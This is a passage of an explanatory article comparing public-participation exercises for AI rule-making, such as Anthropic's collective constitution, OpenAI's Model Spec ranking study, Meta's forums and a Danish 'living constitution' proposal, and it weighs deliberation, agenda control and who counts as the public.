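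The exercise had a small effect on products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a disability rights principle from this research to Claude's constitution.

### Asking about answers instead of principles

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach for its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to particular prompts and never had to read the document. The steps were:

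1. **Prompts and answers.** OpenAI picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. It generated three answers to cover different views and took a fourth from GPT-4o.
2. **Rankings.** Each participant ranked the answers to between five and 20 prompts, explained the choices, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.
3. **Comparison.** A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by its reading of the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time.
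4. **Proposals.** Where they disagreed, a researcher or a reasoning model drafted changes to the document.
5. **Review.** OpenAI's internal process adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

Participants disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These disagreements were more specific than those Polis brought out, probably because participants were looking at actual answers. The design also collects people's reasons, which ordinary comparisons usually don't. If one person picks an answer for its warmth and another picks it for its brevity, their explanations can show the difference.

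GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this may partly explain why it agreed with participants, rather than the document describing what they want. OpenAI also chose every prompt, and a different selection could have produced a figure much higher or lower than 80%.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a vendor's blog, OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content written for a broad audience. Participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the proposal on tailored political content, citing the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting, and postponed the one on erotica.

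Participants ranked answers on their own, so this was a rating exercise, and its results fed into a written rule book. Earlier pilots, mentioned in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had also consulted around 1,000 people. In another project, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets the objectives and experts write the rules for achieving them.

### Who has actually deliberated?

Participants in Anthropic's exercise, the best-known example of deliberative AI training, voted on one another's statements but couldn't reply to them. Huang and colleagues say that letting people deliberate might have produced a more reflective public voice.

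Meta's Community Forums did involve discussion. The company ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which usually surveys a sample of people, gives them balanced briefing material, has them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. Kris Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, reports that the programme has grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) presents the programme as a model for public engagement but doesn't trace any particular chatbot answer back to a forum.

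In Google DeepMind's STELA project, published in 2024, researchers also held discussions about language model outputs with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. Choosing these groups reflects, more than a census-matched sample would, the idea that people with relevant experience notice harms others miss. The project aimed to find out which norms these groups cared about, so it didn't try to estimate what the whole public thinks.

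Rose also lists newer projects, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. They mostly concern public policy, so their recommendations would normally affect a model only through a law or a company's decision.

The most detailed recent proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), suggests how a country such as Denmark could write and keep revising a constitution for a national AI model. Citizens would propose and challenge principles, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. The proposal has been simulated but not put into practice.

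| Exercise | Who took part | Did they discuss? | What the result reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | No, they proposed and voted | A research model, and one principle in Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, they ranked answers and gave reasons | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta's Community Forums | Members of the public in several countries | Yes | Advice to companies |
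| STELA | Four under-represented US groups | Yes | Findings about norms |
| Beltoft and colleagues | 1,000 simulated citizens | No, the simulation models votes | A proposed procedure |

No project in the table combines real discussion with a documented training run. The projects in which people talked produced advice or findings, while those that affected a model or its rule book collected votes or rankings.

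### Would discussion change the ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues suggested that some PRISM participants had made up their preferences on the spot, and discussion could help such people work out what they think. It could also prompt raters to consider wider consequences. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged each answer without doing this. For instance, they judged erotica without thinking about children's safety or emotional dependence.

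A small change in raters' preferences could change a reward model's scores considerably. Suppose members of group 2 hear from people who have had panic attacks before speaking in public, and their chance of picking the gentle reply to the presenter rises from 20% to 40%. In the 60/40 population, the pooled rate rises from 0.62 to 0.70 and the score gap from 0.49 to 0.85. If discussion instead persuaded members of group 1 that gentle replies are patronising, the gap would shrink or reverse.

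There is little direct evidence that discussion changes how people choose between chatbot answers. Surveys before and after a forum can show that opinions changed, but the cause could be the briefing material, the experts, the other participants or the extra time to think. Separating these causes requires a control group that reads the same material without discussing it. The organiser also has to choose the material and experts, which is another way to influence the outcome.

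Discussion also reduces the effective sample size, because people who talk at the same table influence one another and their later choices are no longer independent. If 1,000 people sit at 100 tables of ten and the correlation within a table is 0.1, the clustering formula for repeated ratings gives an effective sample of 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 530 people. One persuasive speaker at each table could produce this much correlation without improving anyone's judgement.

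These exercises also don't show whether deliberated principles produce a better model than pooled ratings do. Huang and colleagues compared the public's principles with Anthropic's, so both of their models relied on a constitution. To test deliberation, a developer would need to draw two groups at random from the same population. One would rate answers, and the other would discuss and agree on principles for an AI judge to apply to the same answers. A third group could then compare the two models without knowing which was which. If it preferred the model trained on ratings, the extra effort of deliberation would need another justification, such as legitimacy.

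### Can people debate a rule they can't interpret?

One such justification is that the public can read a constitution. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues, written principles are easier to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. A citizen who dislikes the rule about objectivity can quote it and propose another. To object to a reward model, they would have to find a pattern in thousands of comparisons, which the company probably hasn't published.

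The advantage is smaller if nobody can predict how a judge will apply the words. If the public votes for "fair and impartial", whoever interprets the phrase still has to make most of the difficult decisions. Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out, and Clifford and colleagues found that AI judges disagree about this too.

Rating concrete cases can help a group check a principle and make it more precise. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, or asking them to judge particular cases. A group could adopt "be kind but brief", see which of the presenter's two replies the AI judge prefers, and revise the principle if it dislikes the result.

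OpenAI's Model Spec already pairs principles with short examples of good and bad answers. But OpenAI didn't show its participants the final changes it inferred from their rankings, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant. Asking the same thousand people whether they agreed with the new wording would have been a fairly inexpensive check.

### Who controls the agenda?

The more serious objection is about power, because companies chose the participants, the examples, the prompts and the cut-offs, then decided what to do with the results. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) makes this criticism of Democratic Inputs to AI, an earlier OpenAI programme that supported outside teams testing ways to consult the public. The teams said OpenAI didn't try to steer them, but many had the impression that it wasn't very interested in the results. The commentary argues that the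 public takes part "in name only" if developers settle a model's purpose beforehand. It also questions whether participation should produce one set of values for one general-purpose model.

Someone has to set the first agenda, though, even in a national assembly. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because a founding process can't get its authority from rules it hasn't yet written. A company can still make its choices easy to challenge. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and the code used to create the constitution, so a critic can try another cut-off or count the groups differently and see which principles change. OpenAI also published its participants' rankings, but neither release lets the public overrule the company.

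Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's ladder, a scale published in 1969, to describe how much power participants have. At the bottom, organisers stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform and consult people without having to act on what they hear. At the top, citizens share or control the decision.

By this measure, OpenAI's exercise was consultation. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final changes, and lists public feedback as one source of revisions alongside internal problems, safety policy and new products. Anthropic promised somewhat more, telling participants in its instructions that it would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". It trained a model on the rules but didn't promise to release it.

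OpenAI defends its final say by citing risks, such as mass manipulation, that participants couldn't see in a handful of prompts. These risks are a fair reason to reject some requests, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company alone, since an independent body could hear the same evidence. Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from giving input to exercising oversight.

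### Recording disagreement, and sharing the vote

Beltoft and colleagues try to address both disagreement and control. Their constitution would give each principle one of three labels. *Settled* principles have no serious opposition. *Underdetermined* ones deliberately leave a question for later, such as which country's law applies. *Contested* ones include a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who supports each and why.

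A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, is held by a group rather than by scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The same committee would write all the versions, so that the minority's isn't the worst drafted. In the presenter's case, the main version might favour a gentle reply and the minority version a brisk one. An assistant could then use the main version by default and offer the minority version to people who want it. Group-aware consensus would have dropped both rules and left no record of the dispute.

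The simulation tests whether hostile citizens could take over the process. The committee has 50 seats, half of them for developers, and a proposal needs 25 votes to pass. Honest members misjudge a harmful proposal 15% of the time, and hostile members vote for it 95% of the time. When hostile citizens proposed harmful rules, the process stayed reliable until they exceeded 55% of the population. When they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it stayed reliable until they exceeded 80%.

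These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. If a share h of the citizens on the committee is hostile, a harmful proposal gets 7.5 + 20h votes on average, or 18.5 votes when h is 55%. If the committee had only citizens, the average would be 7.5 + 40h, reaching 25 when 44% were hostile. If all 25 developers were hostile and every citizen honest, a harmful proposal would average 27.5 votes and usually pass. The simulation mostly shows that a reliable half of a committee can restrain an unreliable half.

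Hostile citizens had almost no effect on the simulated process when developers held three quarters of the seats, but Beltoft and colleagues admit that this arrangement reduces citizens' power. The simulation also labels every proposal as harmful or harmless in advance, whereas real committees would spend much of their time disputing whether proposals are harmful. Even without hostile citizens, the simulated committee fell behind, and 23% of harmless proposals never made it into the document.

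Beltoft and colleagues offer no technical protection against what they call participation washing, in which the committee ignores what citizens tell it. They can only urge developers to take contributions seriously. A binding rule would be stronger, such as a duty to respond to every principle that passes a set level of support, or to publish the reasons for rejecting it.

### Which public should decide?

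Jessica Dai asks who the public is, a question that comes before all of these. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a workshop about using public feedback to evaluate AI and considers three answers: a system's users, the people researchers recruit, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. Each group would bring different concerns to a discussion about principles.

Users' conversations show what people do with a chatbot, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards. They also leave out people who avoid chatbots. Dai mentions polls in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A constitution written by users could therefore differ from one written by the whole country, even if both groups followed the same procedure.

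Recruited participants can answer more detailed questions, but people who are willing to take part may differ from those who aren't. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that workshop participants weren't sure how this affects who signs up. Deliberation may make this problem worse, because someone who will click through 40 statements for a small payment may not be able to give up a weekend for an assembly, particularly if they have children or work shifts. Organisers can pay more, cover childcare and draw invitations by lot, but people can still decline.

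Self-selection is worst in open reporting, because people who had a bad experience are more likely to come forward. Reports are therefore a poor estimate of what most people want, but they are useful for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about. A developer could use reports from anyone to suggest topics, then let a randomly invited group decide what to do about them.

The right group to consult also depends on the principle being decided. Users have a strong claim to decide how warmly an assistant speaks to them. But rules about political persuasion also affect voters who have never used a chatbot, and Anthropic's screening questions would have excluded many of them.
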